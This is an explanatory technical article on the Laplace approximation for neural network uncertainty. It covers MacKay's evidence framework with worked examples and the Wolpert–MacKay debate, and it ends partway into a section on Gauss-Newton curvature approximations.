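# The linearised Laplace approximation for neural network uncertainty

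## What the method estimates and the ideas it needs

The Laplace approximation adds error bars to the predictions of a neural network that has already been trained. It replaces the single setting of the weights found by training with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution centred on that setting, and takes the distribution's width from the curvature of the training loss. The distribution is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because the data fix the weights tightly, and wide where the loss is nearly flat, because many settings fit about equally well. When making predictions, the linearised version also treats the network's output as a straight-line function of the weights close to their trained values. This gives a formula for the error bars and keeps the network's own prediction as the mean.

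*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a technique for approximating integrals that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774. David MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992.

### The problem with a single answer

A network with fixed weights produces one output for each input. A classifier outputs a list of class probabilities, and the largest is the network's confidence. It gives these probabilities for any input. For example, Miani (2026) points out in the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that a network trained to tell cats from dogs still returns a value for a picture of a pizza.

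Far from the training data, the confidence of a ReLU network, the most common architecture, can be badly wrong. Its units compute max(0, t), so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each. An input that moves outward in a fixed direction eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the class scores and the gaps between them change in proportion to the distance. The softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the weights. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel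 values are bounded.

Neural networks are no longer generally overconfident on familiar inputs. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image architectures with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, cut the calibration error of the newer model ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 (on a scale defined below). But on heavily corrupted images it made the calibration of another newer model, EVA, worse. Because temperature scaling uses the same constant for every input, it cannot respond to how unfamiliar a particular input is. Taking uncertainty about the weights into account can do this, because that uncertainty affects some predictions much more than others.

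### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Here θ is the list of all the weights, f(x, θ) is the network's output at input x, and D is the training data. The *likelihood* p(D | θ) is the probability that the network with weights θ assigns to the training targets. For a classifier, it is the product of the probabilities the network assigns to the correct labels of the training examples. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the cross-entropy loss. Squared error is likewise the negative log likelihood, up to scaling and a constant, when the targets are modelled as f(x, θ) plus Gaussian noise.

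The *prior* p(θ) expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α, where α is the *prior precision*. Minus its logarithm is

(α/2) (θ₁² + θ₂² + … ) + constant,

which is the penalty that practitioners call weight decay. Anyone who trains with weight decay is therefore already using a Gaussian prior, whether or not they think of it that way. Only the scaling needs care. Most training code averages the loss over the N examples instead of summing it, and the decay coefficient then equals α/N. With 50,000 examples, a coefficient of 0.0005 on half the sum of squares means a prior precision of 25, or a prior standard deviation of 0.2 for each weight.

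This prior is used mostly for convenience. As Miani notes, it gives a high density to setting every weight to zero, which will often fit the data extremely poorly, and how to choose a prior properly remains an open question.

Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients into the *posterior*, the distribution over the weights once the data are in:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator p(D), the model evidence, does not depend on θ and matters only for comparing models or priors. If L(θ) is the full training loss, including both the data term and weight decay, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)). The weights that minimise the loss therefore maximise the posterior, and are called the *MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate*. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses pretrained weights in place of the MAP estimate and notes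 that this is an approximation unless the original training used weight decay of a strength consistent with the prior.

A Bayesian prediction uses the whole posterior. It averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

If all the plausible weight settings agree at x, the average looks like the prediction of any one of them, but it spreads out if they disagree. Nobody can compute the posterior or this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so Laplace's method is used to approximate the posterior.

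### Laplace's method on a coin

Take a single unknown θ with log posterior density g(θ), and let θ* be the peak. A second-order Taylor expansion around θ* has no linear term, because the slope at a peak is zero:

g(θ) ≈ g(θ*) − (h/2)(θ − θ*)², where h = −g″(θ*).

Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and variance 1/h. Computing the approximation therefore only requires finding the peak, measuring the curvature there, and inverting it.

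Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and let θ be its chance of heads. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 alike, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so that, up to a constant,

g(θ) = 7 log θ + 3 log(1 − θ).

The slope, 7/θ − 3/(1 − θ), is zero at θ* = 0.7. The curvature there is h = 7/0.7² + 3/0.3² = 14.3 + 33.3 = 47.6, and the standard deviation is 1/√47.6 = 0.145.

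The exact posterior for the coin is a beta distribution with standard deviation 0.131, so Laplace's method overstates the spread by about a tenth. The exact posterior is also skewed to the left. Its mean is 0.667, which is the probability of heads on the next toss after averaging over the posterior. The Gaussian is symmetric about 0.7 and puts about 2% of its mass on impossible values above 1. These errors shrink with more data. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.0458 under Laplace's method and 0.0453 under the exact posterior. But a network often has more weights than training examples, so a large data set does not necessarily make the approximation accurate for a network.

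### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the next toss has two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains even if we know the coin's bias exactly, so more tosses do not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the bias, and it shrinks as we see more tosses. Under the exact posterior after 10 tosses, the variance of the next toss (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0) is 0.222, of which 0.205 is aleatoric and 0.017 epistemic. After 100 tosses with the same share of heads, the aleatoric part is still about 0.21, while the epistemic part has dropped to 0.002.

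A classifier's softmax output describes aleatoric uncertainty, given one setting of the weights. The spread of the posterior over the weights adds epistemic uncertainty, which the Laplace approximation is used to estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model class and input features chosen.

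### Many weights at once

With many weights, the single number h becomes the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss L at the MAP estimate θ*. The approximation reads

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹),

a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the Hessian. H is the sum of a data part, the curvature of the likelihood term, and a prior part, which for the Gaussian prior is α times the identity matrix. The prior thus adds the same curvature in every direction and sets a floor where the data supply none.

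Two weights are enough to show what the matrix does. Let the output be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with noise of variance 1 and prior precision 1, and let all twelve training examples have the same input, (1, 1). The data then carry information about the sum θ₁ + θ₂ and none about the difference. The Hessian has 13 in both diagonal places and 12 in both others, and its inverse has 0.52 on the diagonal and −0.48 off it. At the familiar input (1, 1) the output is the sum of the weights, and its epistemic standard deviation is 0.28. At the input (1, −1) the output is the difference, and the standard deviation is 1.41, exactly what the prior alone would give. A method that kept the two variances of 0.52 and dropped the negative covariance would report 1.02 at both inputs, and the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar would vanish. (Because this model is linear with Gaussian noise, the Laplace approximation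 is exact here. For a real network it is not.)

The same example shows how weight uncertainty limits the confidence of ReLU networks far from the data. Scaling the input (1, 1) by ten multiplies both the output and its standard deviation by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two-class networks with a Gaussian over the weights, and using a standard approximation to the average, confidence far from the data has an upper bound below 1. They also showed that a wider prior lowers confidence at every input, including familiar ones. If a network is already underconfident on familiar data, as the newer models of Hekler and colleagues were, a wider prior makes that underconfidence worse, so choosing the prior's width involves a trade-off.

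The formula presents two difficulties. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, which take up about 400 terabytes at 32-bit precision. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances, so most implementations replace it with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues.

A deeper limitation is that the approximation is local. Its Gaussian shape comes from cutting off the Taylor expansion and is not evidence that the true posterior is Gaussian, which for a neural network it generally is not. Networks trained from different random starts settle in different minima of the loss, and a single Gaussian covers the region around only one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this the main reason ensembles of separately trained networks tend to give better uncertainty estimates. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger,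 Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) were less worried, because relying on one minimum did less harm on their benchmarks than one might expect.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Three scores are common in the literature. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) on test data is the average of −log p(y | x, D), where y is the true answer. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class adds 0.105 to the sum being averaged, 0.5 adds 0.693, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. The NLL is lower when the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies and when they are more informative.

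The *expected calibration error* (ECE) looks at honesty alone. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. To compute ECE, sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Say a classifier makes 15 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 12 are correct, and 5 with confidence 0.6, of which 4 are correct. Accuracy is 0.8 in both bins and the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so

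ECE = (15/20) × 0.1 + (5/20) × 0.2 = 0.125.

If all 20 predictions go into one bin, average confidence is 0.825, accuracy is 0.8, and the ECE falls to 0.025, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. ECE figures from papers that bin differently are therefore hard to compare. A model can also reach a low ECE by predicting the overall frequency of each class for every input, which is calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart.

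*Out-of-distribution detection* uses a model's uncertainty to distinguish foreign inputs from familiar ones. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The score depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so a method can become much less confident on foreign inputs without detecting them any better. In the 2021 experiments of Daxberger and colleagues with networks trained on handwritten digits, one Laplace variant applied to the last layer cut average confidence on foreign images from 75.0% to 56.1%, while the AUC went from 96.5% to 96.4%. The 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg still rates last-layer Laplace near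 or below plain softmax confidence at this task.

### The method in four steps

1. **Train.** Fit the network in the ordinary way, with weight decay, and take the resulting weights as the MAP estimate. The remaining steps leave these weights alone, so they also work on a network downloaded from elsewhere.
2. **Measure curvature.** Compute the Hessian of the loss at the trained weights, or a stand-in small enough to store and invert. Most of the engineering goes into this step.
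3. **Set the prior.** Choose the prior precision α, which controls the overall width of the Gaussian. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the two common routes: tune α on held-out validation data, or maximise an approximation to the model evidence, which needs only the training data.
4. **Predict.** Carry the uncertainty from the weights over to the outputs. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax*, a software library for the method, offer both standard options. One draws weights from the Gaussian and runs the original network with each draw. The other, linearisation, replaces the network with its first-order expansion in the weights and obtains the spread of the outputs in closed form. For classification, a further approximation then turns that spread into class probabilities.

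## MacKay's evidence framework

The width of the Gaussian over the weights depends on the prior precision α and, in regression, on the amount of noise in the targets. Ordinary training does not provide either value. In 1992 MacKay showed how to estimate both from the training data, without a validation set. His method picks the values that maximise the model evidence, which is the probability of the data after averaging over all weight settings and the denominator in Bayes' theorem.

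### Error bars without a noise level

Error bars from curvature are slightly older than MacKay's work. Denker and leCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1991), were working at AT&T Bell Laboratories on a network that read handwritten digits. They placed a Gaussian around the trained weights, took its widths from the second derivatives of the loss, and carried the spread through to the outputs. For output j they obtained the variance

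σⱼ² = Σᵢ (∂fⱼ/∂θᵢ)² / (β hᵢᵢ),

where hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight i. An output gets a wide error bar if it reacts strongly to weights that the data leave loose. The calculation is cheap, because its cost grows in step with the cost of computing the output itself. It uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, though, and so ignores every interaction between weights.

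The factor β expresses overall confidence in the training data. With a squared-error loss, β is the inverse of the noise variance. Quadrupling β halves every error bar, so a formula with an unknown β gives the relative sizes of the error bars but not their actual sizes. Denker and leCun had no procedure for finding β, and admitted in a footnote that it was "not as easily measurable as we would like".

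The missing procedure came from image reconstruction. Countless sharp images are compatible with one blurred and noisy photograph, so reconstruction needs a regulariser, a penalty that favours some images over others, and the strength of that penalty must be chosen. Gull (1989) derived a Bayesian rule for choosing it in *Developments in Maximum Entropy Data Analysis*. He and John Skilling built the approach into MemSys5, a software package that, according to its manual (Gull and Skilling, 1999), reconstructs images, power spectra and similar quantities from arbitrary data. MacKay credits the framework to Gull and Skilling in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), which he presents as a review for people who work on neural networks. He applied the framework to networks in a companion paper that year, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*.

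### The evidence as a Gaussian integral

Take N target values tₙ with Gaussian noise of variance 1/β, and a network with k weights. Let

E_D = ½ Σ (f(xₙ, θ) − tₙ)² and E_W = ½ Σ θᵢ².

Training then minimises

M(θ) = α E_W + β E_D,

which is the loss L(θ) of the previous section up to a constant. The position of the minimum depends only on the ratio α/β, the usual weight-decay strength. The error bars depend on the two values separately.

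The likelihood is exp(−βE_D) divided by its normalising constant (2π/β)^(N/2), and the prior is exp(−αE_W) divided by (2π/α)^(k/2). Multiplying them and integrating over the weights gives the evidence for a particular pair of values α and β:

p(D | α, β) = (β/2π)^(N/2) (α/2π)^(k/2) ∫ exp(−M(θ)) dθ.

Laplace's method deals with the integral. Replacing M by its second-order expansion around the MAP estimate θ* turns the integrand into a Gaussian bump of height exp(−M(θ*)), whose volume depends on the determinant of the Hessian H:

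∫ exp(−M(θ)) dθ ≈ exp(−M(θ*)) (2π)^(k/2) / √(det H).

Taking logarithms,

log p(D | α, β) ≈ −βE_D − αE_W − ½ log det H + (k/2) log α + (N/2) log β − (N/2) log 2π,

with E_D and E_W evaluated at θ*. For a model that is linear in its weights the formula is exact. For a network it is as good or as bad as the Gaussian approximation itself. Anyone who has already computed H for the error bars has all the ingredients.

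### The determinant as an Occam penalty

Choosing the model that fits the data best always favours the most flexible one. The evidence avoids this because it is a probability distribution over data sets and must sum to 1. A flexible model spreads this probability over many possible data sets, leaving less for each. A rigid model concentrates it on a few, so it has higher evidence if one of those is observed.

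Suppose a model has one weight, with a uniform prior over a range of width 100, and the data narrow the weight down to a range of width 1. The evidence is then roughly the best-fit likelihood times 1/100. MacKay, following Gull, calls this ratio of posterior width to prior width the *Occam factor*, after Occam's razor, the principle that one should not prefer a complicated explanation without need.

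With many weights the ratio becomes one of volumes. Let λ₁, …, λₖ be the eigenvalues of the data part of the Hessian, that is, of β times the second-derivative matrix of E_D. The prior adds α to each, so the eigenvalues of H are λₐ + α, and two of the terms in the log evidence combine into

−½ log det H + (k/2) log α = −½ Σₐ log(1 + λₐ/α).

If three directions have eigenvalues 100, 10 and 0.1, and α is 1, they lower the log evidence by 2.31, 1.20 and 0.05 respectively. Together they shrink the plausible volume to about 1/35 of its size under the prior. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the first two directions, which the data determine well. A direction about which the data carry no information adds nothing to the Occam penalty, so the penalty is not a count of parameters.

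MacKay's curve-fitting examples show that the evidence penalises extra parameters in some models but not in others. When he fitted polynomials to 37 noisy points from a curve with sharp corners, the evidence rose steeply as he added terms, peaked at 38 coefficients and then declined gently, because each further term let the curve do something new. When he used bell-shaped bumps of a fixed width instead, adding more brought no penalty, because it hardly enlarged the set of curves they could produce. A peak with more coefficients than data points looks suspicious, and MacKay attributes it to the poor match between polynomials and corners. On a second, smoother data set, the best polynomial had 11 coefficients.

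MacKay had generated the smoother data from a Hermite function (a polynomial times a Gaussian) with three coefficients. The Hermite family had a log evidence of 42.2 and the second-best family had 27.1, so the data were more than three million times as probable under the correct family. A neural network with six hidden units had a log evidence of 25.7, slightly below the second-best family.

### Counting well-determined parameters

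The evidence is a function of α and β, and one could search for its maximum numerically. Setting its derivatives to zero gives more insight. Begin with α. The fitted weights move when α changes, but M is flat at its minimum, so their movement has no effect to first order. Only the explicit dependence on α remains:

−E_W − ½ Σₐ 1/(λₐ + α) + k/(2α) = 0.

Multiplying by 2α and rearranging,

2αE_W = k − Σₐ α/(λₐ + α) = Σₐ λₐ/(λₐ + α) = γ.

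Each term λₐ/(λₐ + α) lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 in directions where the data dominate the prior and close to 0 where the prior dominates. The sum of the terms, γ, is the *number of well-determined parameters*. With eigenvalues 100, 10 and 0.1 and α = 1, the terms are 0.990, 0.909 and 0.091, and γ is 1.99, so the data determine about two of the model's three parameters.

For β, note that every λₐ is proportional to β, so the derivative of log det H with respect to β is γ/β. Setting the derivative of the log evidence to zero gives

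2βE_D = N − γ.

Both conditions are familiar from elementary statistics. The prior variance 1/α equals the sum of squared weights divided by γ, the number of well-determined weights, rather than k. The noise variance 1/β equals the sum of squared residuals divided by N − γ. Subtracting γ corrects for the well-determined weights fitting some of the noise, which makes the residuals too small. Statisticians divide by N − 1 for the same reason when they estimate a standard deviation around a fitted mean. With 40 target values and γ = 10, dividing by 30 instead of 40 raises the estimated noise variance by a third.

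The derivation treats the second derivatives of E_D as fixed while α changes. This holds for linear models, but in a network the second derivatives change with the weights, and MacKay neglects this change.

The curvature of the evidence at its maximum also shows how precisely the data determine α. The standard deviation of log α is about √(2/γ). This is 0.82 when γ = 3, so α is known to within a factor of about 2.3, and it falls to 0.1 when γ = 200.

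### Alternating training and re-estimation

The two conditions do not give α and β outright, because E_W, E_D and γ depend on them. MacKay's procedure goes back and forth until the values agree:

1. Choose starting values for α and β, and initialise the weights at random.
2. Train the network for a while on M(θ) with α and β held fixed.
3. Compute the Hessian at the current weights and, from its eigenvalues, γ.
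4. Reset α to γ/(2E_W) and β to (N − γ)/(2E_D).
5. Return to step 2 and carry on from the current weights, until nothing changes much.
6. Evaluate the log evidence of the finished network, then repeat the whole procedure from other random starts and with other architectures.

Suppose the squares of the weights in the three-direction example add up to 4. Step 4 then gives α = 1.99/4 ≈ 0.5. The weight decay was too strong by a factor of two, and training continues with a weaker penalty.

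The Hessian takes the most computation. Finding its eigenvalues takes time proportional to k³, but step 3 needs only the trace of H⁻¹, which Skilling had shown how to estimate by random sampling in time proportional to k². Much larger networks need approximations to the curvature that take less computation. MacKay also extended the framework to classifiers, which have no β to estimate, and made their class probabilities less extreme where the weights were uncertain.

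In a paper on a 1993 competition to predict energy use, MacKay listed the procedure's advantages over tuning on held-out data. It can use all the data for training, and it adjusts the regularisation constants while the network trains. The evidence, unlike a validation score, is not a noisy measurement. Because one can compute the gradient of the evidence, the procedure can also set many regularisation constants at once, whereas a grid search over validation error quickly becomes impractical. But the update rule remained a heuristic for more than twenty years. In 2016, Li, Mao and colleagues formally justified it and showed that, under a Gaussian assumption, it is closely related to expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with unobserved variables.

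### Several minima and symmetric copies

The formula for the evidence assumes one peak, but a network's posterior has many, some of them exact copies of each other. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit, if the unit computes an odd function such as tanh. A network with h such units in one layer therefore has h! × 2ʰ equivalent weight settings for every minimum that training finds, or about 3.7 billion with ten units. Each copy holds the same posterior volume, so MacKay multiplies the evidence by the number of copies. This factor cancels in comparisons between networks of the same size, but going from ten to eleven hidden units adds log 22, or about 3.1, to the log evidence.

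MacKay in effect treats each minimum as a separate model with its own Gaussian, α, β and evidence. This avoids summing over all minima, which is impossible because nobody can find them all. One can then choose the minimum with the highest evidence or combine several.

MacKay warned that the Gaussian approximation becomes unreliable when there are few data points relative to the number of weights. The rule of thumb from his experiments was about three data points per weight. Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1993), avoided the Gaussian assumption by using Monte Carlo simulation to draw weight settings from the posterior, which required much more computation. Most networks today have far fewer than three data points per weight, so applying evidence maximisation to them goes beyond what MacKay's tests support.

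### The robot arm

The main test in *A Practical Bayesian Framework* used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The network predicted the two coordinates of the hand from the two joint angles. MacKay generated 200 training pairs from two regions of the input space separated by a gap, and added noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the outputs. He trained about 100 networks with different numbers of hidden units and different starting points, and compared the evidence of each with its error on test data.

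The evidence rose quickly with the number of hidden units, peaked at roughly ten to twelve, and then fell. Training error alone could not have shown this peak, because it tends to keep falling as a network grows. The evidence is less reliable for the largest networks. A network with two inputs, twenty hidden units and two outputs has 102 weights, while 200 pairs supply 400 target values, or about four per weight. This is close to the ratio at which MacKay expected the Gaussian approximation to break down.

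The error bars grew as the input moved away from the training data. They rose only slightly in the gap between the two regions of data, because a smooth function that fits the data on both sides has limited freedom in between.

MacKay needed the full Hessian to get this pattern because data usually constrain combinations of weights, which a diagonal approximation cannot represent. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the true standard deviations were 0.28 at the familiar input and 1.41 at the unfamiliar one. The diagonal entries of that model's Hessian are both 13. Inverting only these entries, as Denker and leCun's method does, gives a standard deviation of √(2/13) = 0.39 at both inputs, which is too wide for the familiar input and far too narrow for the unfamiliar one.

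Networks with higher evidence should have generalised better, but at first a sizeable group had both low test error and low evidence. In these networks the weights in one layer were typically much larger than those in the other, and MacKay traced the problem to the regulariser. Using a single α for all weights means assuming that the weights in every layer have the same typical size. This assumption can't be right in general, because the size of the weights depends on the units of the inputs. For example, recording the joint angles in degrees instead of radians makes the inputs about 57 times larger. Dividing the weights into the hidden units by the same factor gives exactly the same function, but changes the penalty on those weights.

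MacKay therefore gave separate prior precisions to three groups: the weights into the hidden units, the biases of the hidden units, and the weights and biases of the output layer. Each group has its own γ, and the same update rule applies. With this prior, the evidence and the test error agreed much better.

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay treats such failures as useful. When the evidence ranks models differently from the test error, every model under comparison may rest on a bad assumption, which the mismatch helps to reveal. His example is image reconstruction, where by his account progress was held up for years because nobody used the Bayesian choice of α. Gull's rule for α at first gave very poor pictures, which exposed the weakness of the regulariser and led people to look for a better one. MacKay notes that a mismatch can also arise without a bad assumption. Test error is noisy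 unless the test set is large, and it measures only the single best fit, whereas the evidence concerns the whole posterior. Two models that make identical predictions can also have different evidence if one was more flexible to begin with.

### Measuring fat in minced pork

Thodberg, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action* (1993), applied the framework to a practical problem at the Danish Meat Research Institute. A network had to determine the fat content of minced pork samples from their near-infrared absorbance at 100 wavelengths. Thodberg reduced each spectrum to its ten leading principal components and used three prior precisions, following MacKay's improved regulariser.

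Thodberg trained networks with between one and eight hidden units. Those with high evidence generally had low test error, but networks with similar evidence still differed noticeably, which is a reason not to rely only on the top-ranked network. The correct Bayesian approach would average the predictions of all solutions, weighted by their evidence. But the Gaussian approximation makes the log evidence uncertain by several units, and a difference of five units changes the weight by a factor of about 150. Thodberg instead formed a committee from the twelve networks with three hidden units whose log evidence exceeded −270, and gave them equal weight.

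The committee's error was 6% lower than the average error of its members and 21% lower than that of a non-Bayesian analysis with early stopping, which halts training when the error on held-out data stops improving. These figures imply that the members' average error was already about 16% lower than the error with early stopping, so most of the gain over early stopping did not come from averaging. The result covers only one data set and one baseline, but it supports the claim that the evidence can replace a validation set.

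Thodberg's error bars had three parts: the noise in the data, the uncertainty about the weights around each minimum, and the disagreement among committee members. The last part allows for other minima, which a single Gaussian misses. He also used the evidence to judge pruning, the removal of connections after training. For networks with six hidden units, the evidence fell slightly after pruning and the test error rose slightly, so the unpruned networks were slightly better by both measures.

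### Wolpert's objection

By then the framework had a determined critic. Wolpert, in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (1993), argued that for neural networks the evidence procedure is an approximation nobody needs. If α is unknown, the rules of probability require a prior over α and an integral over all its values. MacKay picks the single most probable α and proceeds as if it were certain. Yet the integral is easy. With a flat prior over α,

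p(θ) ∝ ∫ α^(k/2) exp(−αE_W) dα ∝ E_W^−(k/2 + 1),

and the unknown noise level yields a similar expression, E_D^−(N/2 + 1), for the likelihood. Their product is the exact posterior up to a constant. It holds for every data set, with no Hessian and no re-estimation.

The exact posterior also looks very different from MacKay's. If the noise level is known, the density becomes infinite where all the weights are zero, so the exact MAP estimate is zero whatever the data. Wolpert called this "a silly answer" and blamed the flat prior, which has infinite total mass. But it follows from MacKay's assumptions, so by this standard the weights that the evidence procedure returns are entirely approximation error. Capping α at a large value does not help much, because the peak is still very close to zero.

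Wolpert also objected to the claim that the data can choose between priors. Integrating over α leaves one fixed prior over the weights, which somebody has chosen before seeing any data. In MacKay's procedure, only the approximation to that prior changes with the data set. In Wolpert's view, the framework therefore does not remove the subjective choice of prior.

Wolpert also criticised the experiments. In *Bayesian Interpolation* the evidence gave α = 2.5 for one data set, with a range of 1.3 to 5.0. Wolpert pointed out that the test error hardly changed over three orders of magnitude around that value, so almost any method of choosing α would have done well. With the robot arm, MacKay changed the regulariser after looking at the test set and then reported good agreement on that same set. The legitimate approach would have been to use a separate validation set, but anyone who has one could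 use it to choose α directly.

Wolpert worked out conditions under which fixing α is a valid approximation to the posterior. The evidence must have a sharp peak, the posterior for the weights must change little as α varies across that peak, and values of α far from the peak must contribute almost nothing for any weight setting. He noted that neither Gull nor MacKay had checked all of these conditions for their own applications.

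### MacKay's reply

In *Hyperparameters* (1996), MacKay accepted the integral over α but disputed its usefulness. We cannot predict directly from an unnormalised density over thousands of weights, so we need a further approximation, and the natural one is to fit a Gaussian at the density's peak. The practical choice is thus between the Gaussian obtained by integrating over the weights and optimising α, and the one obtained by integrating over α and optimising the weights.

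The two calculations turn out to be nearly the same. With a flat prior on log α, integrating α out produces a prior that acts on the weights just like ordinary weight decay, with an effective strength of

α_eff = k / Σ θᵢ², whereas the evidence procedure gives α = γ / Σ θᵢ².

The only difference is that k replaces γ, which hardly matters if the data determine almost every weight. But if a network has a million weights and the data determine only a thousand, the decay is a thousand times too strong for weights of a given size, and it then shrinks those weights further.

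MacKay compared optimising α with integrating it out, using an example of imaginary widgets. Each widget has a property measured with noise of standard deviation 1, and the true values come from a zero-mean Gaussian with unknown variance 1/α. Four widgets give readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Optimising α gives α = 0.124 and estimates of ±2.8 and ±2.5 for the true values. Integrating α out and then finding the peak of the resulting posterior gives an effective α of 0.145 and estimates of ±2.8 and ±2.4. The error bars are 0.9 in both cases.

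Then he added four unmeasured widgets. The evidence procedure's results for the measured widgets do not change, because an unmeasured widget adds nothing to γ. The other method now gives an effective α of 79.2, estimates of ±0.040 and ±0.035, and error bars of 0.11. It places the true value of a widget with a reading of 3.2 near zero, with little uncertainty. Large networks contain many weights that the data barely constrain, and these correspond to the unmeasured widgets.

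The peak is misleading because, in many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from most of the probability. In a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions and unit variance, 90% of the probability lies in a shell of radius 31.6 and thickness 2.8. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times higher than in the shell, but the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. Integrating over α mixes Gaussians of many widths, and the narrowest ones dominate the peak because their central density is so high. Wolpert's exact MAP estimate of zero is therefore the correct point of highest density, but it gives almost no information about where the weights probably are. MacKay advises integrating over as many variables as possible and optimising only the few that remain. A network has thousands of weights and only a handful of prior precisions, so this means integrating over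 the weights and optimising the precisions.

MacKay conceded that his Gaussian is not an accurate copy of the posterior density, but argued that it only needs to capture the distribution of low-dimensional quantities, such as a single prediction. For linear models with Gaussian noise, he showed that fixing α shifts the mean and spread of such a quantity by only a small fraction of its standard deviation, of order 1/√γ, provided the evidence has a single sharp peak. The exception is the direction of the fitted weight vector, where the error bars can be too narrow, and he gave a correction for it. A γ as small as 3 is often enough for the approximation to work. With very noisy data, the evidence may have no maximum, and α then goes to infinity. When γ is small, MacKay keeps α as an explicit variable and integrates over it last.

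This answers the charge that the procedure is needlessly approximate, at least for anyone who wants predictions with error bars. It does not answer Wolpert's complaint about the reused test set, or his question of why one should not simply use cross-validation. MacKay's bounds also assume the Gaussian over the weights, and he expected, but did not show, that the lessons would carry over to nonlinear models. *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (MacKay, 1999), the journal version of the reply, again concludes that fixing α introduces negligible error in predictions under straightforward conditions, while maximising over the weights after integrating α out introduces a serious bias.

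## Curvature matrices that scale: Gauss-Newton and Kronecker factors

MacKay's robot-arm networks had around a hundred weights, so he could compute and invert the whole Hessian. Networks now have millions or billions of weights, which makes this impractical, so most implementations approximate the Hessian in two steps. They first drop the part that can produce negative curvature, which leaves the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). They then either keep only the GGN's diagonal or approximate each layer's block as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices (K-FAC).

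### Why the full Hessian fails

For a network with k weights, the memory needed to store the full curvature matrix grows with k², and the time needed to invert it grows with k³ (*σTransfer*, 2026). With ten million weights, inversion takes about 10²¹ operations, or about twelve days on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ per second. With a billion weights, it would take about 30,000 years on the same machine.

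The second obstacle is negative curvature. Laplace's method assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, where no direction curves downwards. Faller and Martin (2025) point out in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* that fully trained networks are in practice at saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

Two weights in a chain are enough to produce a saddle point. Let the output be θ₁θ₂x, with one training example (input 1, target 1), noise variance 1 and prior precision α = 0.1. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 the gradient is zero. The Hessian has diagonal entries of 0.1 and off-diagonal entries of −1, so its eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.9. Inverting it gives an impossible variance of about −1.1 along the direction in which both weights increase together.

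### The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

The loss on training example n depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Differentiating it twice with the chain rule therefore gives two terms:

H_data = Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ + Σₙ Σ_c gₙ_c ∇²f_c(xₙ, θ).

Here Jₙ is the Jacobian at input xₙ, and Λₙ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. gₙ_c is the derivative of the loss with respect to output c, and ∇²f_c contains the second derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. The first term is the GGN, and implementations discard the second.

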